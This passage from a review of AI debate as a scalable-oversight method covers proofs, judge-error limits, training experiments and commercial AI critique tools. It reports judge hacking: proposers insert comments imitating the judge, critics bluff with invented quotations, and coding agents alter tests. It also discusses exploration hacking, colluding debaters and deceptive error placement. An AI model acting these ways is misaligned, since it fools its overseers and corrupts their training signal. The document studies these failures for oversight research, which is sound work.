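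Suppose Alice presents 100 sub-claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Because Alice can't identify the false one either, the sub-claim she picks is almost certainly true, so Bob is off by one percentage point and Alice scores almost nothing.

But Bob could use the same estimates against an honest argument. If all 100 parts are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, he can insist that exactly one is false. He is then off by only one percentage point on each part, but completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol therefore protects only *stable* arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong when each sub-claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. For a conclusion that needs all of its 100 parts, ρ is 100.

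If Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses even when her conclusion is true. If she is lying, she earns almost nothing on average, whether her argument is stable or not. Instability therefore leads users to miss some correct answers but not to accept false ones.

The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's best estimates depend on how Alice plays. The proof shows that good estimates exist, but its procedure for finding them requires knowing the true answers.

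 If q is the number of sub-claims, the computing power that the proof allows Bob also includes a factor of

$$2^{3q}$$

which is about a billion for 10 sub-claims and a 90-digit number for 99. The first version of the theorem was also wrong, because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it, and the corrected paper of July 2026 names them as authors.

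### Checking an AI agent's study

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen also proposed simpler rules. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine that Alice is an AI agent that has carried out a social science study. Even an expert would struggle to check all of it, because such a study involves many choices and some requirements that nobody thought to write down. For example, Alice shouldn't calculate results for hundreds of subgroups and then report the most surprising one. Bob, another model, looks for faults under these rules:

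1. Alice makes a claim, such as that a statistical assumption in her study is justified.
2. She splits the claim into sub-claims and marks each one true or false. A rule that everyone accepted in advance, such as a majority vote, must lead from her markings to her claim, or she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in the markings. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
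4. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, favouring those that matter most to the result. Alice splits that sub-claim, and the process repeats.
5. After an agreed number of levels, a person judges the sub-claim that remains. Alice wins if the person agrees with her marking, and Bob wins if not.

Suppose everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Each sub-claim then concerns one paper. Alice says that two thirds of the papers support the assumption, when in fact no more than half do. At least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers must be false entries, and they are all among the two thirds that she marked as supporting. A random check of those papers finds a false entry with probability at least

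$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The probability that ten independent checks all miss is at most 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. This bound doesn't depend on the total number of papers, so ten checks work as well for 9,900 papers as for 99.

If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single false entry can decide the result. One random check of the 50 finds it only 2% of the time, and ten checks find it about 18% of the time. Bob would have to check all 50 to be certain of finding it. But the rules let him show instead that the claim is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses even if her count is right.

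The next table shows other cases with 99 papers. If most papers don't support the assumption, at most 49 do, so Alice's count must include at least one false entry for every paper she counts beyond 49.

| Papers Alice counts as supporting | Fewest false entries if she is wrong | Sensitivity | Chance that one check finds a false entry | Chance that ten checks all miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50.0 | 2.0% | 81.7% |
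| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 10.9% | 31.5% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18.3% | 13.2% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 25.8% | 5.1% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 38.8% | 0.7% |

For rules other than a majority vote, Li and colleagues use a measure called *fractional block sensitivity*. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of errors that would change the result weighs at least 1 in total. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights under this condition. With 66 supporting papers out of 99, Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 3.9. He then draws sub-claims at random in proportion to their weights. If Alice's claim is wrong, her false entries weigh at least 1 out of ρ, so each draw picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

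A conclusion that needs all of its n parts has a sensitivity of n, because any one error could overturn it. The conference schedule that Zhang and colleagues describe is an example, because it has to meet all its requirements.

If a person can't judge a paper directly, Alice has to split that sub-claim too, and the probabilities at each level multiply. With a sensitivity of 4 at each of three levels, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64, and 191 debates raise this to 95%. Each debate needs one human judgement. Checking everything would mean judging 970,299 final sub-claims if each claim splits into 99 at each of the three levels.

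Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules could do much better if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for it. In the three-level example, any method that is right 95% of the time, whether or not Alice's claim is true, needs at least 58 human judgements. Their guarantee also improves on that of prover-estimator debate because it covers each individual question, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

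Bob only has to do a calculation and make a random draw, so he doesn't need to know whether any paper is sound. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove him because, they argue, debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, at least one of them truthful. A classic theorem shows that a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted model. But the judge's questions rely on an exact mathematical description of the calculation, and no such description exists for a step like "ask a person whether this study is sound".

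Chen and colleagues prove that one model is still enough if the result would stay the same after a small fraction of the human answers changed. The judge can then rely on spot checks. An earlier proof shows that no general method with one model works without that condition, because a result can depend on every answer. Li and colleagues describe the condition as a special case of their own condition, in which every answer has equal weight. In the example with 66 supporting papers, a random check across all 99 finds a false entry at least 17% of the time, compared with 26% for Bob's draw from the 66.

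An opponent who had read the papers could do better than either by going straight to a false entry. Li and colleagues leave open whether some set of rules could use that knowledge to give a stronger guarantee.

### What the proofs assume about the judge

In Li and colleagues' protocol, the person's answer to the final question is correct by definition. Real judges make mistakes, and each additional check gives them another chance to make one. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 5% of true sub-claims. If a single rejection makes Alice lose, an honest Alice will lose about 40% of the time over ten checks.

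Counting rejections helps when there is only one level. Out of ten checks, an honest Alice would fail 0.5 on average, while one who falsely claimed two thirds would fail at least 2.5. But with three levels, an honest Alice would lose 5% of debates through the judge's mistakes and a dishonest one might lose only 6.5%, so telling them apart with 95% reliability would take about 2,600 debates instead of 191.

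Asking several people and taking the majority answer, as Chen and colleagues suggest, reduces random mistakes but doesn't help if everyone overlooks the same statistical error. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) states the underlying assumption that the whole procedure is safe when people answer its small questions, despite their random and systematic errors. Debate is then a way to carry out that procedure with less work. If careful people would reach the wrong conclusion after checking every step, a perfect debate would lead to the same wrong conclusion.

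That is a serious limitation for research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that AI safety research involves many tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

A judge's mistakes may do even more damage when models learn from the verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, describe problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is right. With k wrong verdicts, its mistakes grow at least in proportion to d × k. A learner that sees the answers directly, k of them wrong, can keep its mistakes not far above k. They also point out that training may not find a winning strategy even when one exists.

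Lechner and colleagues question another premise of the theory, that an AI system's advantage over people lies in computing power. They think the advantage more likely comes from facts that the system has learned and people haven't. This seems right for the electricity forecast, where a model's main advantage over an analyst is that it has read more filings and reports.

### Which conclusions split into stable parts

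Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who proposed prover-estimator debate, expect arguments to be stable when many uncertain pieces of evidence support a conclusion, as in empirical science and law. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, since one bad step can ruin them. The researchers suggest having software check the mathematical parts of an argument and saving debate for the rest.

Laws and contracts can be as fragile as proofs. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who gained enormous power by slipping a few key phrases into laws he drafted. A random check of the clauses would probably have missed those phrases.

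How well debate can check the electricity forecast depends on the forecast's sensitivity. If the forecast multiplies the number of servers by the power each one draws and by how busy they are, it needs all three inputs and its sensitivity is 3. Suppose each input rests on two thirds of the available sources, with a sensitivity of 4. The two sensitivities multiply to 12, so one debate exposes a false forecast with probability at least 1/12, and 35 debates raise this to 95%. If the forecast instead needs 400 separate inputs that must all be right, its sensitivity is 400 and random checks are nearly useless.

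The wording of a claim also affects how sensitive it is to errors in the estimates behind it. Suppose Alice estimates that the number of servers will grow by a factor of 1.7, and power per server and use by a factor of 1.1 each. Electricity use would then grow by a factor of 2.06. The claim that it "will double" fails if any one of the estimates is 3% too high, but the claim that it "will grow by at least half" holds even if all three are 9% too high. A limit on sensitivity would push the agent that writes the report towards claims with a margin for error, and away from the overstated claims that Singha Roy and colleagues often found.

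The rule for combining the parts can also be wrong, and random checks of the parts won't reveal that. Studies that found no effect may never have been published, or all 66 supporting papers may rely on the same faulty dataset. According to the forum post of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, debate and similar methods may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. In the electricity example, dozens of reports might repeat one vendor's sales forecast, and each would still pass a check of whether it supports the claim.

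Alice could add a sub-claim that her sources are independent of one another. This would raise the sensitivity of the 66-paper claim from 3.9 to 4.9, since the conclusion would now need that sub-claim as well as the majority. But a judge who reads one paper at a time cannot tell whether the sub-claim is true.

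## How training models to debate differs from prompting them

Proofs about debate assume that both sides play about as well as possible. Prompting a model to criticise a report doesn't make it play that well. The model uses the skill it already has, and it will repeat its mistakes on later reports because its weights don't change when an objection fails.

In the 2018 proposal's training game, a model plays both sides of many debates, a judge picks the winners, and reinforcement learning makes winning moves more likely. Suppose a proposer keeps writing that data centres' electricity use "will double" and citing one vendor. If critics keep winning by pointing to the single source, the proposer gets more reward when it cites several sources and makes a weaker claim, so it can learn to do this without being told to be careful.

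Training rewards winning, though, and honesty only indirectly. Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would be the winning strategy if lies are harder to tell than to refute. Both agents would then try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every *Nash equilibrium* (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only its own). Training would also have to reach such an equilibrium and stay near it. Irving and colleagues describe how it could fail to do so if the agents learn to be honest, forget how to answer a liar, and then lose to the next dishonest strategy that comes up in training.

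### Training debaters on hidden stories

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) ran the first training experiment to make a judge more accurate, reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used the same kind of short stories as Michael and colleagues, again hidden from the judge. The debater was a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on earlier verdicts, mostly to make its confidence more reliable.

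At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches, and the researchers continued the debate from each one to the end. The debater then learned to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. After training on about 15,000 such pairs, it won 67% of debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the training did not reward debaters for making the judge accurate.

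Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing. The judge accepted their answers 50% of the time instead of 36%, but it got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The debaters had learned to quote almost twice as much of the story. The consultants seem to have quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. A different judge, GPT-4o, favoured almost exactly the same debaters, but the consultants' methods of persuasion worked much less well on it.

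Letting debaters respond to each other added little to judges' accuracy, which was 77% after debates and 75% when judges read side by side the speeches of two consultants who hadn't seen each other's. The experiment also assigned the sides, so each debater defended a wrong answer half the time. It could therefore show that training helps a judge, but not that a model gives better answers of its own after training.

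### A critic that trains with the proposer

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the answers themselves in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. They chose competition mathematics because every problem has a known answer, then withheld those answers from the training. One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both proposer and critic under different prompts. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each round of the game went as follows:

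1. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, also reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of the eight votes in its favour. The critic gets 1 − r. If six votes go to the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
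5. Training adjusts the model in both roles. The judge is *frozen*, meaning that it never changes.

The judge could solve about 66% of the problems on its own. The model started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge, as a new model might overtake the older one that supervises it.

The researchers compared this with ordinary RLAIF, where the judge reads the solution without a critique, and with training on the true answers, which gives a rough upper limit.

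| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap between a fallible judge and an answer key. That is 45% of a gap of less than five points. The researchers put the probability that debate's peak is really higher at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident, because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

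### Why the judge's steadiness matters more than the peak

Without a critic, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell while the reward kept climbing, which is a clear case of judge hacking. The proposer began inserting comments that imitated the judge or an approving critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

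The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

$$\frac{ac - bd}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+d)(b+c)}}$$

Here a and b count the right and wrong answers that the judge approves, and c and d count the wrong and right answers that it rejects. For example, a judge might see 100 answers, 74 of them right. Early in training it approves 70 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Later it approves all 74 right answers and 24 wrong ones. A developer who saw only the average reward, which rises from 0.80 to 0.98, would think training was going well, but the coefficient falls from 0.62 to 0.24.

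With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. This is a convenience in mathematics, where a developer with an answer key can keep the version from the peak. An electricity forecast has no answer key, so nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, and the developer gets whatever model training ends with. A method that holds its best accuracy is then more useful than one that peaks slightly higher but soon collapses.

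The researchers also worry about what else a model learns when cheating is rewarded. The blog post for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives the example of a coding agent that gets a high reward by altering the tests. If this works often enough, the agent might start to act as though the ends justify the means in other situations too.

The debate runs differed from the others in two ways that would slow hacking along with all other learning. They used a quarter of the learning rate, so the model changed less at each step, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. These differences probably don't explain the whole result, because in a further experiment, a weakened judge stayed steadier when the proposer could answer the critique.

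### When the reward and the prompt disagree

In most of the debate runs, the critic was prompted to be an "Honest Broker" that confirms correct solutions and objects only to flaws that matter. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because the proposer usually gets the reward when the critic concedes. A critic prompted to present the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

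The DeepMind researchers also told proposers to give wrong answers. One proposer wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After training, these proposers solved problems about as well as the other proposers, because a correct solution was the easier way to win. So the reward can override an instruction, whether good or bad. The test is mild, as the researchers say, because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one that is following a prompt.

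Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training at all. In its best-of-ten test, Arcadia Alignment found almost no benefit from strengthening an ordinary prompted critic. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, critics that weren't trained did no better than having no critic.

Arcadia Alignment gives a possible reason. Its method selects among answers to one question at a time, so it can't show a proposer learning a trick that works on every question. Such tricks seem to matter, because when DeepMind trained on a fifth of the problems, skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics did. A comment that imitates the judge works on any problem, unlike a method for counting triangles. A critic can adapt to such a trick if it is trained too, but otherwise it may keep being fooled.

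### The critic that won by writing at length

In the first DeepMind runs, the critic had no length limit. Its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. The proposer's accuracy collapsed, probably because a proposer learns from differences in reward. If the critic wins whatever the proposer writes, right and wrong solutions get the same reward.

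The researchers fixed this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty for going over, but left the critic's private reasoning unlimited. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training without some such restriction. The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before writing its attack, while the proposer has to write something that will survive any attack.

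Even the short critiques were disappointing. Some identified steps the proposer had skipped, but others quibbled over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, or announced in bold capitals that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. This matters less to the researchers because they would keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth. On this view, the critic may even lie, provided that the proposer learns to give correct answers.

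The word limit would probably restrict critics more outside mathematics. A critic can name a wrong step in an algebra problem in 50 words, but might need far more than 150 to explain why an electricity forecast relies on one boom year and why the other sources don't fix the problem.

Two further tests show that the results depend heavily on the judge. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then won with bluffs, including invented quotations from the solution. When the proposer was allowed to reply, the judge focused on the mathematics again, though the reply was also full of capital letters and accusations. Training with the weakened judge and a reply produced a proposer nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique alone. Adding a reply did not help the normal judge.

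In the other test, the researchers rewarded critics according to the true answers. The critics became fairly good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but they were slow to learn how to convince the judge of what they knew, perhaps because its verdicts were too erratic to learn from or because it rarely changed its mind. A better-informed critic is therefore not enough if the judge doesn't respond to good arguments.

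### A similar game in which the judge got worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its results with theirs, in which the proposer became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism.

With the weaker judge, debate training produced better proposers than training without a critic, but worse ones than training on true answers. In the longer version of the game, the critic spoke twice and went last. It learned to agree with the solution at first, then condemn it fiercely once the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, but accuracy still rose.

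These two trends are compatible. If a harsh critic gets the judge to approve only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, the judge rejects most good work but still approves correct solutions three times as often as wrong ones, so the proposer still learns to be correct. The proposer loses that incentive if the two rates become equal, as they seem to have done in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

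The setups differ in several ways that could explain the results.

| | Google DeepMind | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B itself |
| Problems | Hard for the model at the start | Mostly within the model's reach at the start |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, roughly 500 to 600 words |
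| Judge during training | Stayed steady for longer | Rejected more right answers |

The DeepMind researchers emphasise the difficulty of the problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems it was given, which they think is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. A proposer with little left to learn makes few real errors for the critic to find, so the critic's best way to win more often is to bluff.

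The length of the critiques may matter just as much. DeepMind's critics also hacked the judge until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words or fewer, and Wells and colleagues allowed several times that. If so, the two experiments agree more than their headline results suggest, since critics in both bluffed when allowed to write long enough critiques. This is a guess, because neither experiment tested the other's settings and the published curves from Wells and colleagues come from a single random seed.

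### What decides how fast a judge gives way

DeepMind's account suggests that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it trains. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (October 2026) asked whether this gap in ability matters more than the quality of the judge alone. Wang trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics in 12 pairings with frozen judges, without a critic.

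One model had to add up the pictures drawn by three children, who drew 5, 8 and 28. It set out every step correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge in the study approved the answer.

The next table shows what happened to the smaller of the two models, with 0.5 billion parameters, over 150 training steps.

| Judge | Model's accuracy | Answers that the judge accepts |
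|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

Wang measured how deeply training had fooled a judge by how much of its original resistance to wrong answers had gone:

$$h = \frac{\text{share of wrong answers accepted now} - \text{share accepted at the start}}{1 - \text{share accepted at the start}}$$

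A judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later has h = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Judges that were initially better at scoring right answers above wrong ones ended with a lower h, as did the larger judge within each model family. Across families, size predicted h poorly, and judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with values from 0.37 to 0.85.

The most telling comparison of speed is evidence against the gap explanation. The smaller model faced a judge six times its size and needed about 26 steps to reach h = 0.5, while the larger model faced a judge five times its size and needed about 90. If the gap determined speed, the smaller model should have needed at least as many steps as the larger one. But Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

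The study also provides little evidence about the situation that worries safety researchers, in which the judge is less capable than the model it trains. Only one judge was smaller than the model it trained, and it solved the problems about as well as that model. The judges answered yes or no without reasoning. The smaller trained model made no detectable progress even when the true answers were used as its reward, so its failure to improve can't be entirely due to the judge. It would be sensible for developers to measure how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones before training on its verdicts, rather than rely on its size.

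### Training on work that has no answer key

None of these debate experiments trained a model on open-ended analysis. The DeepMind researchers list this as the most important open question and expect such training to be harder. Calculation eventually exposes a bluff in mathematics, but there may never be a way to settle whether a plausible argument in a forecast is right. Elasky and colleagues also warn against assuming that their results with untrained critics transfer to less clear-cut tasks.

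Some related work has started on free-form writing. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a text generator against an adversarial critic, because an open-ended answer must meet so many unstated requirements that checking them all would be impractical.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a model to write abstracts for medical research grants, and trains its judge at the same time. The writer keeps finding new features that fool the judge, and the judge adapts to each one. The judge also trains on older abstracts so that it can still detect earlier tricks. Five other AI judges test the result. Before this training, they were fooled by at most 4% of the model's abstracts. A higher figure afterwards would show that the abstracts had become more convincing to AI models, and the researchers' own reading suggests that the arguments became more coherent, but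 neither shows that the proposed science is sound.

DeepMind suggests a similar test for debate, in which the judgments of a stronger model that takes no part in the training are treated as correct. This would expose a proposer that had learned the weak judge's quirks, but it would miss any error that the strong and weak judges share.

DeepMind's judge ruled only on the last line of each solution, so a proposer could win with flawed reasoning if its answer happened to be right. An analyst needs the reasoning to be right too, because the forecast's assumptions will guide later decisions. Debate training also depends on both sides trying to win, but two copies of one model could in principle cooperate to fool the judge. The DeepMind researchers rely on starting with a model that doesn't yet do this.

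Old forecasts might partly test training on analysis. A team could train models to debate 2018 projections of electricity use, using only sources from that time and without showing the judge the measured consumption. It could then check whether the trained proposer's forecasts for other countries or years became more accurate. A forecast can be right by luck, so the test would need many of them. It would also need models that hadn't already learned the outcomes.

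## How commercial debate and debate for oversight compare

In Microsoft's Critique, Claude improves GPT's draft and the check ends once the user has the better report, whereas in Google DeepMind's experiment, when the judge rejected a solution, training changed the model that wrote it. Many of the other differences between commercial debate and debate for oversight follow from this one.

| Feature | Commercial checks | Debate for oversight |
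|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve a report before somebody uses it | Supervise a model whose work people can't fully check |
| Reward for the models | None during the check | Winning the judge's verdict, if developers train on it |
| Opposed sides | Rare, though Bracket22's Doocy attacks every thesis | Usual, though some critics may agree |
| Who judges | The reviewing model, a summarising model or the user | A separate person or model |
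| Judge's ability | Often similar to the drafting model's | Usually below the debaters' |
| Deception | Vendors mainly look for honest mistakes | The method should work even if a model misleads on purpose |
| After the verdict | A revised report, or a choice between reports | A training signal, or a score in an experiment |

The purposes overlap more than the table suggests. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on oversight research, Julian Michael gives a long report on public policy or scientific experiments as an example of work that people can't supervise. A company might put the same kind of report through Critique to improve that report, whereas Michael wants a signal for training the model to write better reports.

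A prompted reviewer doesn't get better at exploiting its judge, because nothing rewards it for doing so. But a company can create similar pressure without training if it keeps generating drafts until the reviewer approves one, because this selects for whatever gets the reviewer's approval. Arcadia Alignment found that picking programs this way lowered accuracy when the judge had no critic.

Deception also changes how to interpret an error rate. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers, AI reviewers caught far more numerical errors than citation errors. Honest mistakes will include some of each kind, but a deceptive model could put all its errors in the citations, where reviewers are less likely to catch them.

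### Where researchers draw the line

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), like Elasky and colleagues, distinguishes debate before a judge from discussion among models, which it calls "multi-agent deliberation". Qian describes oversight and improving answers as related but distinct purposes.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* instead contrasts a training protocol with an "inference-time improvement technique", which gets better answers from a model without changing it. Elasky and colleagues trained no models, so by that standard their experiment resembles a commercial check.

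Other researchers care most about whether the debaters oppose each other. In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a reader whom the authors call Julian objected that a critic free to agree "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", a grader with extra steps around it. He wanted oversight research to test adversarial debate. The authors accepted that their format was not adversarial and said they hoped to train models in both kinds of debate.

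A product can count as debate by one standard and not by another. At Bracket22, Doocy argues an assigned side and Brian Kelly judges, but no model learns from his decisions. Critique has no separate judge, no opposed sides and no training on the verdict.

### Commercial use as a field trial

The best evidence that commercial checks can test oversight comes from software. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that reads every proposed change to OpenAI's own code. By October 2025, it also handled more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz calls this "scalable oversight in practice". The supervision problem is real because AI systems already write more code than people can carefully read.

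Research on critics shaped OpenAI's deployed code reviewer. McAleese and colleagues' earlier critic handled simpler tasks, and OpenAI found that a deployed reviewer also needed access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code. With both, it caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms.

Deployment also lets researchers watch for a model exploiting weaknesses in its own checks, since OpenAI's code writer and reviewer use the same underlying model. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by AI. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that the two kinds of code may differ.

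But a field trial can count only the errors somebody eventually notices. An author who changes code after a comment probably found it useful, though other bugs may remain. When OpenAI tested how much computing power the reviewer needed, it used only bugs that people had already confirmed. Oversight researchers worry most about errors that neither the reviewer nor the person would find.

### Only a shared name

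The first opposing argument is that a vendor can't cite Irving and colleagues' theorem in support of a product whose models don't follow the rules the theorem requires. *TRACE* (2026) says debate's guarantees hold only for formal protocols with optimal play and specified judges, and don't apply "to ordinary multi-agent LLM discussion".

The two uses also need different critics. Trębacz and colleagues say that a check used in training should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises false alarms. A reviewer that people read should comment only when the expected benefit is worth their time. They want comments that maximise

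$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

Here p is the probability that the comment is right, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the harm from a false alarm.

Suppose a real bug would take a programmer 50 minutes to deal with later, checking a review comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. A comment with a 60% chance of being right saves 30 − 10 − 2 = 18 minutes on average. At 20%, it wastes 4 minutes on average, so the reviewer should not post it, even though one in five such comments identifies a real bug. OpenAI deliberately accepted a reviewer that misses slightly more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. The reviewer's popularity with programmers is therefore weak evidence that a similar critic would make a good training signal.

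This argument is right about guarantees and incentives, but it goes too far if it implies that cooperation has no place in oversight. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models work together to find where they disagreed, examine the evidence, and either agree or isolate the crux. Non-expert models then judged correctly 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after standard debate. Microsoft's Council already lists where two reports differ, so asking its models to find the crux would be a small addition.

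Cooperation has a weakness if the models can't be trusted, because neither has a reason to expose the other. Commercial use is a reasonable field trial of how well critics find mistakes and how readers respond to them, but it doesn't test whether competition makes a model honest.

### The safety case, premise by premise

Developers write a *safety case* to show, step by step and with evidence, that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, on a task that would take a person one to two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. Before anyone uses the paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the developers accept it only if it passes every debate.

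The argument first requires that training has taught the agent to debate about as well as possible. This could fail through *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids a winning move so that training never reinforces it. For example, it might avoid a strong counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out. One idea is to keep training the opponent while leaving the agent unchanged. If the agent's reward barely falls, it probably wasn't avoiding winning moves.

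Commercial checks don't meet this premise because they don't train models to debate. They also don't need to meet it if they only have to catch honest mistakes, since a company can plant errors and count how many the critic finds. That test isn't enough if the critic might be hiding its ability, because the critic could report the planted errors and omit a real one.

The next premise is that skilled players of this game mostly give correct answers. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process, M, that explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each. M would cost far too much to run, so debate has to reach nearly the same answers by following one line of argument at a time. This requires three things:

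- Obfuscated arguments must not win. Commercial checks have no rule against them, and a complicated false argument could defeat a reviewer too.
- Judges must answer the small questions without serious systematic errors. A commercial check needs this whenever a person decides which objections to accept, but Microsoft's published tests of Critique don't measure it.
- Small errors must not change the conclusion. This matters for commercial reports too, and nothing in Critique's published process limits how fragile a report's argument may be.

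Critique does have one advantage here, because a reviewer who reads the whole report may notice that a word changed its meaning partway through the argument. A judge who sees only the final sub-claim may miss the change.

The argument by Buhl and colleagues also depends on the agent staying honest during deployment, so developers would keep running debates on its work and retraining it. Commercial checks do not meet this condition, but they need a substitute because a new model can change how often a reviewer misses errors. A publisher could repeat its planted-error test after every model update. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases more generally for neglecting long-term use. In other safety-critical industries, a safety case guides decisions throughout a system's life.

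The last premise is that the setting can tolerate some errors. Suppose 1% of an agent's claims are wrong, the errors are independent, and a report contains 100 claims. The chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

but the chance of five or more is only about 0.3%. If it takes five wrong claims to do serious harm, this error rate may be acceptable. If one wrong claim could sink a merger, it isn't. Many commercial reports meet this premise because a person reads them before acting and can correct a mistake later. Reports behind a single irreversible decision don't.

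Buhl and colleagues point out that asking whether a paper contains untrue claims may not catch statements that are true but subtly misleading. The checker's debates have the same gap, which matters to publishers because smoothed claims could pass.

They conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". Elasky and colleagues say their own experiment tests only one prerequisite, that debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal. Good results from a commercial check would support at most that prerequisite.

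### Which findings carry over

Findings about prompted critics are the most useful to companies because commercial tools also use such critics. The critic still has to be better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge still has to check what the critic says, though one good critique may be enough.

The updated forum post also reports that, with the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it correctly identified) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop probably comes from critics making mistakes on harder problems, but the authors suspect that judges often accept the critic's verdict without checking it, even when told to verify the answer themselves. Editors with little time may do the same.

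Companies should also choose the baseline carefully. On the mathematics problems added in that update, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after debate, 0.682 after consultancy and 0.750 when it saw only the answer, so debate did better than consultancy but no better than showing the judge the answer alone. A publisher that doesn't use debate would usually have someone read the report, so it should compare debate with that.

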